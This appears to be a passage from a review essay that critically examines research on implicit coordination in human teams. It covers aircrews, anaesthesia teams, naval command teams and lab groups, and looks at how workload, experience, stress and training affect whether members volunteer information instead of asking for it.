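Nguyen and colleagues calculated three measures from the players' movements. Exploration diversity was how much individual players differed in the squares they visited. Proximity adaptation was how much the average distance between medics and engineers changed from one part of the mission to the next. Movement specialisation was

*E* × (1 − *O*),

where *E* is how similar the two roles were in the spread of their movements over the map, and *O* is the share of all visited squares that both roles visited. If medics covered 60 squares and engineers 50, with 10 in common, they visited 100 different squares between them and *O* is 0.1. With an *E* of 0.8, the team would score 0.72.

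Of the three measures, only specialisation predicted performance, with a correlation of 0.38. Teams tended to score better when their medics and engineers covered the map about equally thoroughly but kept to different parts of it. Together, the three measures explained 20 per cent of the variation in performance, but this result was not statistically significant. A moderate change in distance may also have been better than a small or large one. Teams in the middle group for proximity adaptation averaged 567 points, against 378 for the low group and 294 for the high group, but the curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to all the teams was not significant overall.

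Nguyen and colleagues suggest that specialisation works largely by raising the team's collective intelligence, its general ability to work well together. But some link between collective intelligence and performance was almost inevitable in their study, because the measure of collective intelligence included the proportion of possible tasks that players completed, and the performance score also counted completed rescues.

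Unlike the anticipation ratio, movement data can capture unspoken adjustments, but they don't show why people moved. Medics and engineers might have kept apart because they anticipated one another's routes, or because they saw the icons and went where there were none.

*Teams without teams* (2026) applies a similar idea to records of who did what and when. It scores coordination as the share of actions that quickly follow an action by someone else. The calculation needs no transcript, but it counts a prompt answer to a question the same as unrequested help. It might also miss someone who anticipates a need and acts before the other person does anything.

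To tell anticipation from overload, researchers would also need to measure workload at the same moment. A questionnaire after the mission comes too late, and a team average can hide one overloaded commander who is delaying everyone. Researchers can prompt each member every minute or so and time the response, since people with a high workload tend to respond more slowly, but the prompts add to that workload. Analysing the team's talk as it happens doesn't interrupt anyone, but it would be circular to treat falling talk as a sign of high workload and then report that teams talk less when workload is high.

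### What the studies leave out

Zimmermann suggests that this variety of measures may be one reason for the conflicting results on implicit coordination. Performance measures also vary. Most of the studies that measured performance relied on ratings by team members or experts, and only eight used objective indicators such as errors or completion times. The study of 14 nuclear control room crews used the anticipation ratio itself as its measure of effectiveness. The ratio correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.65, but using it this way means assuming that anticipation is good for performance.

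Most studies ignored features of the task in their analyses. Lifting a patient with a possible neck injury requires several people to move at the same instant, so counting "one, two, three" aloud makes sense however well they know each other. Preparing a drug while a colleague prepares the defibrillator requires much less coordination. A team that moves from the lift to the drug will probably talk less, and a total message count would make that look like a shift towards implicit coordination.

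The most surprising omission is team members' experience. Researchers agree that implicit coordination depends on knowing the task or one's teammates, but of the 32 studies in Zimmermann's count (one more than the review's stated total), 13 reported neither how experienced members were at the task nor how long they had worked together, and only four reported both. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the "experienced teams" in a study were strangers skilled at the task or longtime colleagues.

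Zimmermann proposes that researchers look at what prompted each action instead of only counting messages. They could show team members a video of their performance and ask what prompted them to act, and which of their own words or gestures they had expected a colleague to act on. Some people would misremember or come up with a reason afterwards. But if a nurse can point to the moment when the surgeon's hand moved, researchers can check that against the recording, which they can't do with a ratio of 3.0.

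## Whether high workload makes experienced teams stop asking

To show that high workload makes experienced teams stop asking, researchers would have to compare busy periods with quiet ones and experienced teams with inexperienced ones. Most have made only the first comparison. Zimmermann counts four studies in which implicit coordination increased with workload and two in which it did not. The four include Grote and colleagues' 2010 study of cockpit crews, whose result disappeared when they compared each crew's proportions instead of pooling everyone's acts. The count omits an experiment by Volpe and colleagues, in which busy teams both asked less and volunteered less, and the Navy training experiment, in which anticipation was no higher under high stress than low. Later writers such as Butchibabu nevertheless treat the shift to implicit coordination as established.

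### Two experiments in favour

Serfaty, Entin and Volpe's 1993 experiment comes closest to the claim. Twenty officers taking a course at the Naval Postgraduate School formed five teams, which had to determine whether incoming aircraft were hostile or neutral. The experimenters varied the time pressure, the share of garbled sensor messages, and the ambiguity of the targets. The upward anticipation ratio, which compares what subordinates sent the leader with what the leader requested, rose with workload.

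Five teams is a small sample, and Zimmermann notes that the result is reported with a probability value (below 0.02) but no other statistics. A bigger problem is that the ratio also rises when a leader is too busy to ask. Serfaty, Entin and Volpe describe implicit coordination as involving a higher proportion of unsolicited information, but the ratio can rise without subordinates volunteering more. The experimenters also didn't report how experienced the officers were or whether they had worked together before.

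Shah and Breazeal (2010) counted volunteered messages directly, which avoids the problem with the ratio. They recruited 30 pairs from MIT and the Boston area to build four structures out of blocks. One partner could handle only the tan blocks and the other only the coloured ones. There were too few blocks to build all four at once, so the partners had to coordinate. Half the pairs worked under time pressure. They could see a timer and were given a "best time" to beat, which the experimenters had set about 20 per cent below the fastest time in a pilot study. The other half could take as long as they liked.

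On the third attempt, the hurried pairs sent an average of 7.6 implicit messages, such as telling a partner that a structure was ready for the next block, while the unhurried pairs sent 4.5. The hurried pairs also finished sooner, in an average of 146 seconds compared with 240, so they sent roughly three such messages a minute compared with one.

This is good evidence that people volunteer more when they are in a hurry, but the hurried pairs still told each other what to do. In Shah and Breazeal's tally of the messages they coded, the hurried pairs gave 64 explicit commands and the unhurried pairs gave 31. (The tally doesn't match the averages for the third attempt, so it presumably covers a different set of messages.) Implicit messages made up a larger share of the hurried pairs' total, as expected (71 per cent, against 55 per cent for the unhurried pairs), but the hurried pairs sent more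 of both kinds, and the tally doesn't count questions separately. Having a record to beat may also have made people try harder, which might lead them to volunteer more whatever their workload.

Neither experiment involved a team known to be experienced. Shah and Breazeal's pairs had at most fifteen minutes to practise before their first attempt.

In a newer study, *Understanding the Impact of Induced Stress on Team Coordination Strategy*, Singh, Ramchurn and colleagues ran two online tasks under time pressure and distracting noise, one for people working alone and one for teams. They took team members' preference for switching between strategies as evidence that coordination shifts from explicit to implicit, but switching could also be a move towards explicit coordination. David (2026) treats shifts between implicit and explicit communication as one way teams keep working when demands fluctuate,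 and on that view a heavier workload need not push every team in the same direction.

### When every kind of message falls

Volpe and colleagues (1996) had 40 pairs of male psychology students fly a simulated F-16 and try to shoot down enemy aircraft. When the workload was high, every kind of message became less frequent, including volunteered information. The researchers had predicted that students who had learned each other's jobs would volunteer more information under high workload and ask for less. The pairs' teamwork ratings also fell, but workload did not affect any measure of how well they did against the enemy aircraft.

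The busy pairs talked less overall, so counting only requests would have wrongly suggested that they had shifted to implicit coordination. But the students had no experience of the task, so a defender of the claim could argue that they had little shared knowledge to rely on. Urban and colleagues also studied students and found that workload had no overall effect on any category of message.

Hospital staff have the training that these students lacked. Zala-Mezo and colleagues observed 23 anaesthesia teams, with three members on average, as they put real patients to sleep. They counted unrequested information, offers of help and unrequested help as implicit coordination. The implicit share of coordination was no larger when the task load was high, but it was larger in phases that followed highly standardised procedures.

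An earlier study by Grote and colleagues, covering 42 cockpit crews and 23 anaesthesia teams, helps to show how much procedures matter. They rated each phase of the work by its task load and by how closely set procedures governed it, and Zimmermann reports the share of communication that was implicit in each phase. Five of the phases bear on the comparison:

| Phase | Standardisation | Task load | Implicit share |
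|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit: take-off | High | Low | 34% |
| Cockpit: problem solving | Low | Low | 19% |
| Cockpit: approach and landing | High | High | 40% |
| Anaesthesia: preparation | High | Low | 41% |
| Anaesthesia: additional preparation | Low | High | 26% |

Take-off and landing both follow strict procedures, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of load. The implicit share is 6 percentage points higher in landing, where the load is high. Take-off and problem solving both have a low load, but the share is 15 points lower in problem solving, where the crew has few procedures to follow. In the anaesthesia teams, the busy phase with few procedures had a much lower implicit share than the quiet, standardised one. These phases involve different work as well as different loads, so the comparisons aren't conclusive, but they suggest that the type of work affects how much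 a crew asks at least as much as the workload does. A crew on a standard approach has fewer questions because the procedure already covers much of what they would need to ask.

Manser and colleagues' study of 24 heart operations is one of the four that Zimmermann counts in favour of the claim. During critical episodes, the anaesthesia staff relied mainly on watching other team members, but they also did slightly more explicit assessing, planning and deciding. Watching was the main form of coordination when surgeons grafted arteries onto a beating heart without the heart-lung machine. The surgeon's work and the anaesthetist's depend closely on each other during this procedure.

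It is unclear whether this counts as a shift towards implicit coordination. Someone watching the surgeon's hands may be about to pass an instrument or ask a question, and Manser and colleagues did not sort their categories into implicit and explicit ones. They also found that senior anaesthetists coordinated in this way more than trainees did. That fits the idea that experience helps, but the senior doctors were also supervising, which partly involves watching.

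### Captains who planned early

Airline crews provide a better test of professionals under pressure, because every crew can face the same emergency in a simulator. In *Team Cognition in the Cockpit*, Orasanu and Fischer (1992) analysed recordings of crews who had to abandon a landing because of bad weather at their destination. As they climbed away, one of the hydraulic systems failed. The crews then had to choose another airport and lower the landing gear and flaps by hand, a slow task that pilots seldom do.

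Eighteen crews had two members and 24 had three. Orasanu and Fischer picked the five crews in each group with the fewest operational errors and the five with the most. They counted how many times per minute the captain and first officer stated goals, plans, predictions or explanations, assigned tasks, or gave commands, before and after the hydraulic failure.

The best captains of two-person crews did roughly what the claim predicts. They used the quiet part of the flight to plan for possible problems, such as an abandoned landing, and gave fewer commands after the failure than before it. The weakest captains planned little and gave more commands once they were in trouble. In three-person crews, by contrast, the best captains nearly doubled their rate of talk about the task after the failure and gave many more commands.

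Orasanu and Fischer attribute the difference to who was flying. In three-person crews, effective captains handed the controls to the first officer and managed the problem by talking. In two-person crews, they flew the aircraft themselves, stated the goals and priorities, and left the checklists and troubleshooting to the first officer. So how much a captain says under pressure depends partly on which job the captain takes. First officers in the best two-person crews also talked more after the failure, so some of the talking had shifted from the captain to the first officer.

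These patterns are tentative because each group had only five crews. Orasanu and Fischer write in their discussion that the best captains of two-person crews talked less in the emergency, but in their results the change was not statistically significant.

They did not count requests for information separately either, and accounts seem to conflict on how often good captains make them. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes a summary of crew research in which captains of more effective crews stated more plans and also requested more information. According to later accounts of Orasanu's 1990 paper, effective captains made fewer requests in busy periods, while their copilots volunteered more information. Both could be right. A captain might ask a great deal over the whole flight but very little in the busiest ten minutes, because the copilot already knows from the earlier questions and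 plans what to watch for.

Stout and colleagues' 1999 experiment with student teams in a helicopter simulation gives this some support. Teams that planned better beforehand provided more information in advance during the busy segments of the mission. But the experiment compared different teams, so it doesn't show that any team changed how it communicated as its workload rose.

### What experience adds

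Leedom and Simon tested whether familiar partners coordinate differently by having 24 Apache helicopter aviators fly some missions with their regular partner and others with one chosen at random from the same company. The aviators averaged 621 hours of flight experience. They rated their coordination from 1 (implicit) to 7 (explicit), averaging 4.2 with regular partners and 4.9 with randomly chosen ones.

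The same people flew in both kinds of crew, so the difference can't come from regular crews having better aviators. But the aviators rated themselves, and because they knew whom they were flying with, they may have expected to need fewer words with a regular partner. Even with regular partners, they rated themselves slightly on the explicit side of the scale's midpoint. Zimmermann reports no comparison of their ratings at different levels of workload, so the result doesn't show what familiarity does under pressure.

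Familiarity with a partner and skill at a task often go together, and Blickensderfer and colleagues tried to measure them separately in 71 women's tennis doubles pairs. Observers rated how quickly each player adjusted her position when her partner moved. Pairs who knew each other better adjusted better, as did pairs with more doubles coaching. Both kinds of pair also had more similar expectations about how they would respond to situations in a match, and this similarity also predicted good positioning. However, Stachowski and colleagues found no relationship between the anticipation ratio and how long nuclear control room crews had worked together.

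Riethmüller and colleagues came closest to studying experience and workload together. They formed nine teams from 24 final-year medical students and gave each team four simulated anaesthesia cases. Every case had a routine phase and then a sudden, dangerous complication. Riethmüller and colleagues measured the proportion of time teams spent on each kind of coordination.

As the teams gained experience, they spent less of the routine phases on explicit coordination and more on implicit coordination. In the complications, neither changed significantly. At the start, the teams coordinated implicitly much more in the complications than in the routine phases, but by the end they did so slightly more in the routine phases. If experience mainly helped teams to stop asking in an emergency, implicit coordination should have increased in the complications rather than in the routine phases.

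The lack of change in complications is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported statistics imply that the analysis used only six teams, which is few enough to miss a real change, and the estimated effects there were not small. Four cases may also be too little practice for emergencies. Students can learn the order of a normal anaesthetic in an afternoon, but each complication may need knowledge that the previous one did not teach. Riethmüller and colleagues had expected explicit coordination to increase in complications, on the reasonable view that an unfamiliar problem calls for discussion.

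In the second manuscript in Zimmermann's thesis, 35 groups of medical students repeatedly used a defibrillator, and what they learned carried over to a new patient. When they moved on to a second patient in cardiac arrest, they needed less talk for their first defibrillation than for their first on the previous patient. They also coordinated more of the steps without speaking, and their messages had become more ambiguous to an outsider.

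These groups had known the task for only minutes, which suggests that a team can develop a shared routine quickly when the task repeats. But both patients needed the same treatment. Riethmüller's complications disrupted the routine, so they are closer to the situations for which people usually recommend implicit coordination. The students showed no clear gain during them. Together, the two studies suggest that practice reduces talk mainly where the work is predictable.

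### Silence from narrowed attention

In 1999, Driskell, Salas and Johnston offered a different account of what stress does to teams. Psychologists had long known that people under stress attend to fewer things, concentrating on whatever seems most central to their task. The three researchers argued that in a team, this narrowing also leads people to concentrate on their own work and stop thinking about how it fits with everyone else's.

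This would make a busy team quiet even if its members weren't anticipating each other's needs. In the combat information centre, a coordinator absorbed in one approaching aircraft would stop thinking about what the tactical action officer has to decide, and so stop volunteering speeds. The officer, absorbed in another contact, would not notice that a speed was missing and so wouldn't ask for it. Requests would fall, as the theory of implicit coordination predicts, but because the team had lost track of what information it needed.

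Volpe's students sent less of everything when they were busy, which fits this explanation better than the original one. In a 2020 study of teams under time pressure and in a crisis, Wang and colleagues also found that people's scope narrowed and that they understood less about what their teammates were doing. But the teams that performed best under stress kept monitoring proactively, so the narrowing does not seem inevitable.

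Stress may also weaken the knowledge that members need to anticipate one another. Ellis (2003), in *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models*, put temporary teams through a simulated command task. Stressed teams had poorer shared mental models and were poorer at knowing who knew what and using that knowledge, which is called transactive memory. Both helped to explain why these teams performed worse. If stress does weaken this knowledge, teams lose some of their ability to anticipate around the time they most need it.

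Ellis also found that stress did less damage to how members got information from each other when they had more information in common beforehand. Experience may help in this way, by protecting a team's usual coordination from stress without making that coordination more implicit.

The 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines flight, one of Ellis's examples, shows that a whole crew can narrow its attention to the same thing. A landing-gear light burned out, and everyone in the cockpit concentrated on fixing the problem. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft slowly descended into the Florida Everglades. The crew members had a shared picture of what they were working on, but none of them could tell the others that they were losing height because none of them had noticed.

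An earlier experiment, *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991), complicates the idea that stressed people turn inwards. It asked 78 students at a Navy technical school to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each student gave a first answer, saw the answer of a partner in another room, and then gave a final one. The partner was in fact a man on videotape, introduced as either a lieutenant or a seaman, and the experimenters arranged for him to disagree most of the time. Some students expected the experimenters to release tear gas into the room during the task, and believed that only their own final score would count for the team.

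Stress made the students more willing to accept the partner's answer, whatever his rank. The share of disagreements in which they gave way rose from 27 to about 40 per cent among students who outranked him, and from 43 to 59 per cent among those he outranked. Driskell and Salas concluded that both leaders and subordinates become more receptive to information under stress, which contradicts the older view that leaders stop listening in a crisis.

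This result is compatible with narrowed attention, because the experimenters showed the students their partner's answer on every trial, so the students did not have to look for it. People under stress might well stop thinking about their teammates yet more readily trust whatever a teammate tells them. That would make volunteered information more valuable under stress, but also make any errors in it more dangerous. The patterns had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether deferring to a partner improved anyone's judgement.

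Rank can also keep people silent when they have noticed what a teammate needs. Driskell and Salas cite flight records in which junior crew members did not give the captain valuable information they had. They also describe a 1971 study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a silent first officer is deferring to the captain or has nothing to add.

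### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Anticipation and narrowed attention both predict fewer requests, so counting requests can't decide between them, and neither can an anticipation ratio. They differ in what should happen to the people who have stopped asking:

| As workload rises | If members anticipate needs | If attention narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Fall | Fall |
| Anticipation ratio | Rises | May also rise |
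| Useful information volunteered | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Needs that nobody meets | Stay few | Increase |
| Knowledge of what teammates are doing | Stays good | Gets worse |
| Requests once the rush is over | Stay low | Probably jump as people catch up |

The row on unmet needs is the most useful, and researchers can measure unmet needs if they create the needs themselves. Suppose an experimenter gives one team member 20 facts that another member will need by a certain time. In a calm period, the second member asks for 12 of them, receives 6 without asking, and never gets the other 2. The experimenter then raises the workload and gives the first member another 20 facts that the second will need.

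One team might now make 4 requests and receive 14 volunteered facts, while 2 facts its members need never arrive. Another might also make 4 requests but receive only 5 volunteered facts, while 11 never arrive. Both teams have cut their requests by two thirds. If every request gets one answer, the ratio of transfers to requests rises from 1.5 in the calm period to 4.5 in the first team and 2.25 in the second. The second team's ratio looks like a moderate improvement, even though its members are missing more than half of the facts they need.

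An experimenter could also use planted facts to test for deference, giving some to a junior member whose captain needs them and others to a member of the same rank as the person who needs them. If stress mainly makes people defer, the junior member should fail to pass on facts more often than the member of equal rank. The experimenter could then interview the junior member to find out whether they had recognised that the captain needed the fact.

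Bell, Fowlkes and Deaton (2003), in *Enhancing Performance Through Improved Coordination (EPIC)*, proposed something similar for software that would monitor an aircrew. They argued that a lapse in coordination requires both a situation that makes lapses likely and silence between people who should be coordinating. In their simulation, a sensor operator guided a pilot over a target, and the planned software would have prompted the operator when the aircraft strayed more than 30 degrees off course or 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. An off-course aircraft is evidence that the pilot needs an instruction, even if the pilot hasn't asked for one.

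The planned software would also have sent a prompt after any 30 seconds of silence, interrupting even pairs who were on course and had nothing to discuss. A test of implicit coordination has to leave such pairs alone. Bell and colleagues recognised the general problem, noting that good coordination can involve very little talk or steady talk, depending on the situation. They tried the task on four pairs without the prompts. Three of the pairs took their picture further from the target when the operator had more to do, and the average distance grew from 340 to 823 metres. That looks like an effect of overload, but without counts of who said what, the trial can't show whether the operators had stopped noticing what the pilot needed.

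Researchers would have to collect such data from teams of known experience, at more than one level of workload, and check that the busier condition was harder for them. Studies like this are still unusual. According to *Evaluating Stress Manipulations in C2 Training* (2026), a paper on training command-and-control teams, researchers mostly measure coordination by surveying people's perceptions of it instead of observing their behaviour in detail over time. Surveys are particularly weak here because a person whose attention has narrowed cannot easily report what a teammate needed and never got.

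## Training teams to volunteer information

If teams do not reliably start volunteering information when they get busy, perhaps they can learn to. The best-known attempt to teach them is the Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training experiment, which Alphatech ran for the US Navy in the early 1990s. Twelve five-person teams took part, half at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island and half at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Each team staffed a simulated combat information centre, and its tactical action officer led it. The teams played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training and another of each afterwards.

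### A situation report every three minutes

Four control teams received no significant training between the two pairs of scenarios. Another four, the training-only teams, learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt to it, for instance by watching for overloaded teammates and anticipating their needs. According to Green, they watched scripted videos of teams doing this well and badly, and practised in two more scenarios. They finished with a video of a retired rear admiral talking about the importance of teamwork.

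The remaining four, the update teams, had the same training, except that a prompt reminded the leader every three minutes to give the team an assessment of the situation. The subordinates also learned how to interpret and use these assessments.

Subordinates who hear an update don't have to guess what the leader believes, and they need to report only what departs from it. Suppose the leader says that track 1234 is probably a climbing airliner and that track 2341 is the main concern. The anti-air warfare coordinator can stay silent as long as track 1234 keeps climbing. If it levels off and turns towards the ship, the coordinator knows that the leader's assessment may be wrong and that the change is worth an interruption.

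Suppose a team is following 20 contacts, and its members would otherwise report on each one every three minutes, sending 20 messages in that time. If the leader gives an update and two contacts differ from it, the team needs only three messages, the update and two corrections. If the leader is wrong about 12 contacts, it needs 13. But silence now counts as agreement, so the leader can't tell from a coordinator's silence whether they have just checked track 1234 or haven't looked at it for five minutes.

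Sperry summarises an earlier Alphatech experiment in the same series, in which hearing the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination but increased errors, and did not make people feel less busy. Green, who took part in the training experiment as a student, warned that updates could lead subordinates to look for confirmation of the leader's view, and recommended training them to speak up when they disagreed. On the Vincennes, a captain who believed that the aircraft was descending would have told everyone in an update to expect a descent, just when somebody needed to read the altitude off the console.

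### How much the ratings improved

Two naval officers at each site rated the teams' performance and teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. Green reports these averages, which combine the low-stress and high-stress scenarios:

| Teams | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Training only | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
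| Training and updates | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

After adjusting for the teams' earlier scores, Green found that training made a significant difference to performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). Stress level made no significant difference to either. The control teams barely improved, so playing more scenarios probably doesn't explain the trained teams' gains, although the trained teams also had extra practice.

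In Sperry's analysis of seven of the teams, leaders rated their workload higher in the high-stress scenarios (13.6 on average) than in the low-stress ones (9.4). Observers also rated those teams as less well coordinated under high stress.

The update teams scored higher before their training than the training-only teams did after theirs, which makes it hard to tell how much the updates helped. Performance rose by 0.83 points in the update teams and 0.72 in the training-only teams, so by a simple comparison of gains, the updates added about 0.1 points.

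Green's method gives a larger estimate of the updates' effect, about 0.6 points. It treats part of any early lead as luck, so in these data a team that starts one point ahead should finish only about half a point ahead. The update teams started 1.13 points ahead of the training-only teams and finished 1.24 ahead. Green did not test whether the difference between these two groups was significant.

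The main result also depends on how the scores are analyzed. Based on the averages and standard deviations in Green's thesis, the three groups' gains alone do not differ significantly in performance (p is about 0.13) or teamwork (about 0.34). Green instead adjusted for earlier scores, which is a reasonable and standard choice when training is assigned at random, as it was here. But with only four teams in each group, the result is fragile. Green also counted each team's low-stress and high-stress scenarios as independent observations, in effect treating 12 teams as 24, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

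Different officers rated the teams at each site, and the scores followed different patterns. In Rhode Island, the control and training-only teams scored near the bottom of the range and the update teams near the top, both before and after training. In California, the groups started out roughly equal and the later improvements were smaller. Green found no obvious explanation, and questioned whether the differences in scores came from the training or from the observers.

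The observers almost certainly noticed when a leader gave regular updates, and those updates raised the scores they gave. On one performance item, they rated whether the leader routinely assessed the threat from new contacts and advised the team. On two teamwork items, they rated whether leaders and subordinates supplied information without being asked. Higher scores therefore partly show that the teams did what they had been trained to do. They are weaker evidence that the teams made better decisions, because the scenarios often didn't establish whether a suspicious aircraft was hostile.

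### What the teams said after training

In their 1999 paper on the experiment, Entin and Serfaty reported that anticipation ratios rose after training, as intended. However, total communication fell only in the low-stress scenarios, even though teams have the most to gain from saying less when they are short of time. People may have had more to report in the high-stress scenarios.

Sperry compared what teams said after the training period, using the four teams with the highest performance ratings and the three with the lowest, regardless of the training they had received. These seven teams sent 8.0 messages a minute under high stress, compared with 6.1 under low stress. Their requests rose from 1.55 to 2.29 a minute and their transfers from 2.95 to 3.83, so the ratio of transfers to requests fell from about 1.9 to 1.7.

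Within each scenario, the workload was light for the first 11 minutes, increased over the next six and then stayed high. In the low-stress scenarios, the anticipation ratio rose over these three periods, from 1.67 to 2.00 and then 2.29. In the high-stress scenarios it fell, from 2.09 to 1.63 and then 1.45.

If good teams became more implicit as their workload rose, the ratio should have risen in both. The pattern is closer to Serfaty and Kleinman's original hypothesis, in which implicit coordination breaks down once the workload becomes very high. But these are only seven teams, chosen from the top and bottom of the rankings, and Sperry did not separate the trained teams from the untrained ones. The subordinates felt they anticipated their leader less well under high stress. Their average rating fell from 5.9 to 5.6 in the best teams and from 5.8 to 4.9 in the worst.

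The best teams also sent more messages than the worst, 7.7 a minute compared with 6.3. Their leaders made 1.24 transfers a minute, compared with 0.78 in the worst teams, and their subordinates made fewer requests. This fits the reasoning behind the updates, since subordinates have less to ask when the leader tells them more.

But the best leaders also asked for information more than twice as often, at 0.51 requests a minute compared with 0.23, so the ratio of information sent to the leader to information the leader requested was only 1.7 in the best teams, compared with 3.4 in the worst. A trainer who used this ratio to judge teams would have ranked the worst above the best. Sperry suggests that the best leaders knew what else to ask, such as a threatening aircraft's altitude and earlier course as well as its bearing, but the observers did not record how valuable each message was. Sperry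 also tested more than 50 measures of communication, so two or three might well have looked significant by chance.

### One experiment, several reports

The experiment has appeared in several publications, which readers could mistake for several successful trials, but none of them replicates it. Green, Sperry, and Entin and Serfaty all used its data. Serfaty (1996) also used the data in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, which describes the same training and 60 participants. A 1998 chapter by Serfaty, Entin and Johnston is almost certainly another account of the experiment, because it comes from the same research programme and calculates the anticipation ratio in the form that Sperry attributes to Alphatech's data from this experiment.

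They also disagree about when the training helped. Serfaty writes that it improved performance "especially in conditions of high stress". In Green's charts, the training-only teams improved more in the low-stress scenarios, while the update teams improved about equally in both. Green did not test whether the effect of training depended on the stress level. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. After the training period, the control teams' teamwork was noticeably worse under high stress, while the trained teams' teamwork held steady. Trained teams could therefore look especially good under stress compared with the controls, even if they had not improved more there.

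The experimenters put these teams together for the study, although people usually describe the shift to implicit coordination as something that experienced teams do. Some members probably knew each other as classmates. Seventeen of the 60 had never served at sea, including eight Air Force officers and four Army officers, but every leader had experience in that role. Sea time did not distinguish the best teams from the worst. Subordinates averaged 53 months at sea in the three lowest-rated teams and 31 in the four highest-rated, but the difference was not statistically significant.

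This suggests that strangers can learn some of these habits quickly, which is encouraging for anyone who has to train an ad hoc team. The training's effect on a crew that has served together for years is less clear. Such a crew might already volunteer the information its members need, or it might have settled habits that are harder to change.

### Which messages are worth volunteering

Trainers who tell people to volunteer more information also have to tell them what kind. A 2016 experiment by Butchibabu and colleagues offers some evidence for this, although it did not train anyone to volunteer information. Thirteen four-person teams searched nine simulated rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them to a drop zone. Players could see only the blocks in their current room and could not see where their teammates were. They communicated by choosing messages from a menu.

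The simplest task called for six blue blocks. A harder one called for 16 blocks in two alternating sequences, with each player responsible for one colour. The hardest called for only six blocks, but in five colours and a fixed order. It took the longest per block, about 26 seconds compared with 15 for the simplest, presumably because players had to fit their actions into a sequence.

Butchibabu and colleagues divided volunteered messages into two kinds. "Deliberative" messages concerned blocks the team still had to deliver, for example that room A2 contained a yellow block when yellow was still to come in the sequence. "Reactive" messages reported what was happening at that moment, such as that a player was in room A1 or waiting outside the drop zone. The same sentence about a yellow block could be useful or useless depending on which blocks remained to be delivered, so the coders had to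 check the state of the task as well as the wording.

In the hardest task, the five fastest teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate than the five slowest. Butchibabu and colleagues treat this as their main finding and suggest training people to tell teammates about their next goal. The evidence is weaker than that recommendation implies, because the difference had a p-value of 0.039 and missed the stricter threshold of 0.017 that they had set to account for several comparisons.

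Speed could also have produced some of the difference. Butchibabu and colleagues compared messages over time, so a fast team could have a higher rate without volunteering more. If two teams each send 12 useful messages, but one finishes in two minutes and the other in three, the faster team has sent six a minute and the slower team four.

The result for reactive messages is stronger. In the simplest task, the slowest teams sent these at a higher rate than the fastest, and the difference easily passed the stricter threshold. Finishing slowly would tend to lower a team's rate, so it can't explain this result, but idleness might. The slowest teams spent about 11 seconds idle for every block, nearly twice as long as the fastest, and a player waiting outside the drop zone has time to tell everyone they are waiting. The messages may therefore have been more a symptom of poor coordination than a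 cause of it.

Even so, the distinction is useful for training. "I am in room A1" helps a teammate only if they can work out what it means for the next block, whereas "Room A2 contains a yellow block" leaves them much less to work out. In the combat information centre, a coordinator who reports an aircraft's new course might add that it will soon reach the distance at which the leader planned to send a warning. The coordinator can add this only if they know the leader's plan, so leaders have good reason to include their next intended action in their updates.

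### Training for the unexpected

Some later trials instead gave teams practice in coping when their usual way of working fails. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared three kinds of training in 26 teams operating a simulated uninhabited aircraft: procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training. Procedural training teaches a set way of doing the task, and cross-training teaches people about their teammates' jobs so that they share more knowledge. In perturbation training, trainers disrupt the team's usual coordination during practice so that its members have to find other ways to work together. The paper recommends perturbation training for simulators, on the grounds that teams can transfer what they learn from these disruptions to new situations.

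Perturbation training addresses a weakness of regular updates. A team can become very good at reporting when events differ from the leader's understanding and still not know what to do if the leader stops giving updates or the radio fails. A trainer could build such failures into practice, for example by having the leader skip an update or give one with a mistake. Subordinates would then learn to notice the omission or error and speak up, the habit that Green feared updates might suppress.

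In *Team coordination dynamics*, participants came back for a second session with either the same teammates or different ones, and the experimenters then introduced unexpected changes to the task. Teams with new members coordinated more stably, and more stable teams overcame more of the changes. The paper concludes that teams without a long shared history were more adaptive. If so, trainers might do well to rotate people between teams instead of always keeping a crew together. However, the difference between the two kinds of team appeared in a specialised analysis of how coordination varied over time, but not in a traditional analysis.

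## When saying less improves performance and when it does harm

Teams that coordinate implicitly tend to perform better, but few studies have tested whether this holds under high workload. In Zimmermann's review, nine of the twelve studies on how implicit coordination affects performance found a benefit. Only four studies in the review examined performance under high workload or in complex work. Two of these, by Stout and colleagues and by Urban and colleagues, found that implicit coordination helps busy teams.

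Some of the nine favourable studies are weak evidence. Three measured coordination with questionnaires and relied on team members' own reports of how well the team had performed. People who think a project went well may also remember their teammates as more helpful than they were. A fourth is Stachowski and colleagues' 2009 study of nuclear control room crews, which used the anticipation ratio itself as its measure of effectiveness.

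The control room study has the advantage of testing real crews. The 61 licensed operators worked in 14 crews of three to six people and had been with their crews for more than two years on average. They managed a simulated crisis, but Zimmermann reports no comparison with calmer work. The crews with high ratios, which supervisors also rated highly, may therefore have been better in calmer work too.

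### Two studies of busy students

*Planning shared mental models and coordinated performance* (1999) reports an experiment by Stout and colleagues with 40 male undergraduates, who formed at most 20 teams. Each team planned a surveillance and defence mission and then flew it in Gunship, a commercial helicopter simulation. Teams that had planned well tended to volunteer more information when the workload was high, and teams that volunteered more information performed better during those periods.

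The usual explanation is that planning builds a shared mental model, which lets members anticipate each other's needs. Teams that planned better did have more similar models of what each member needed to know, but teams with more similar models did not communicate more efficiently when busy. The experiment therefore supports the theory's claim that volunteering information improves performance, but not its claim that shared understanding leads members to volunteer it.

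Planning may have helped in a simpler way. If two people agree beforehand that one will report the heading at a certain point, that person can do so without inferring what the other is thinking. It may also be that the more capable students were better at planning, communicating and flying, without any of these causing the others.

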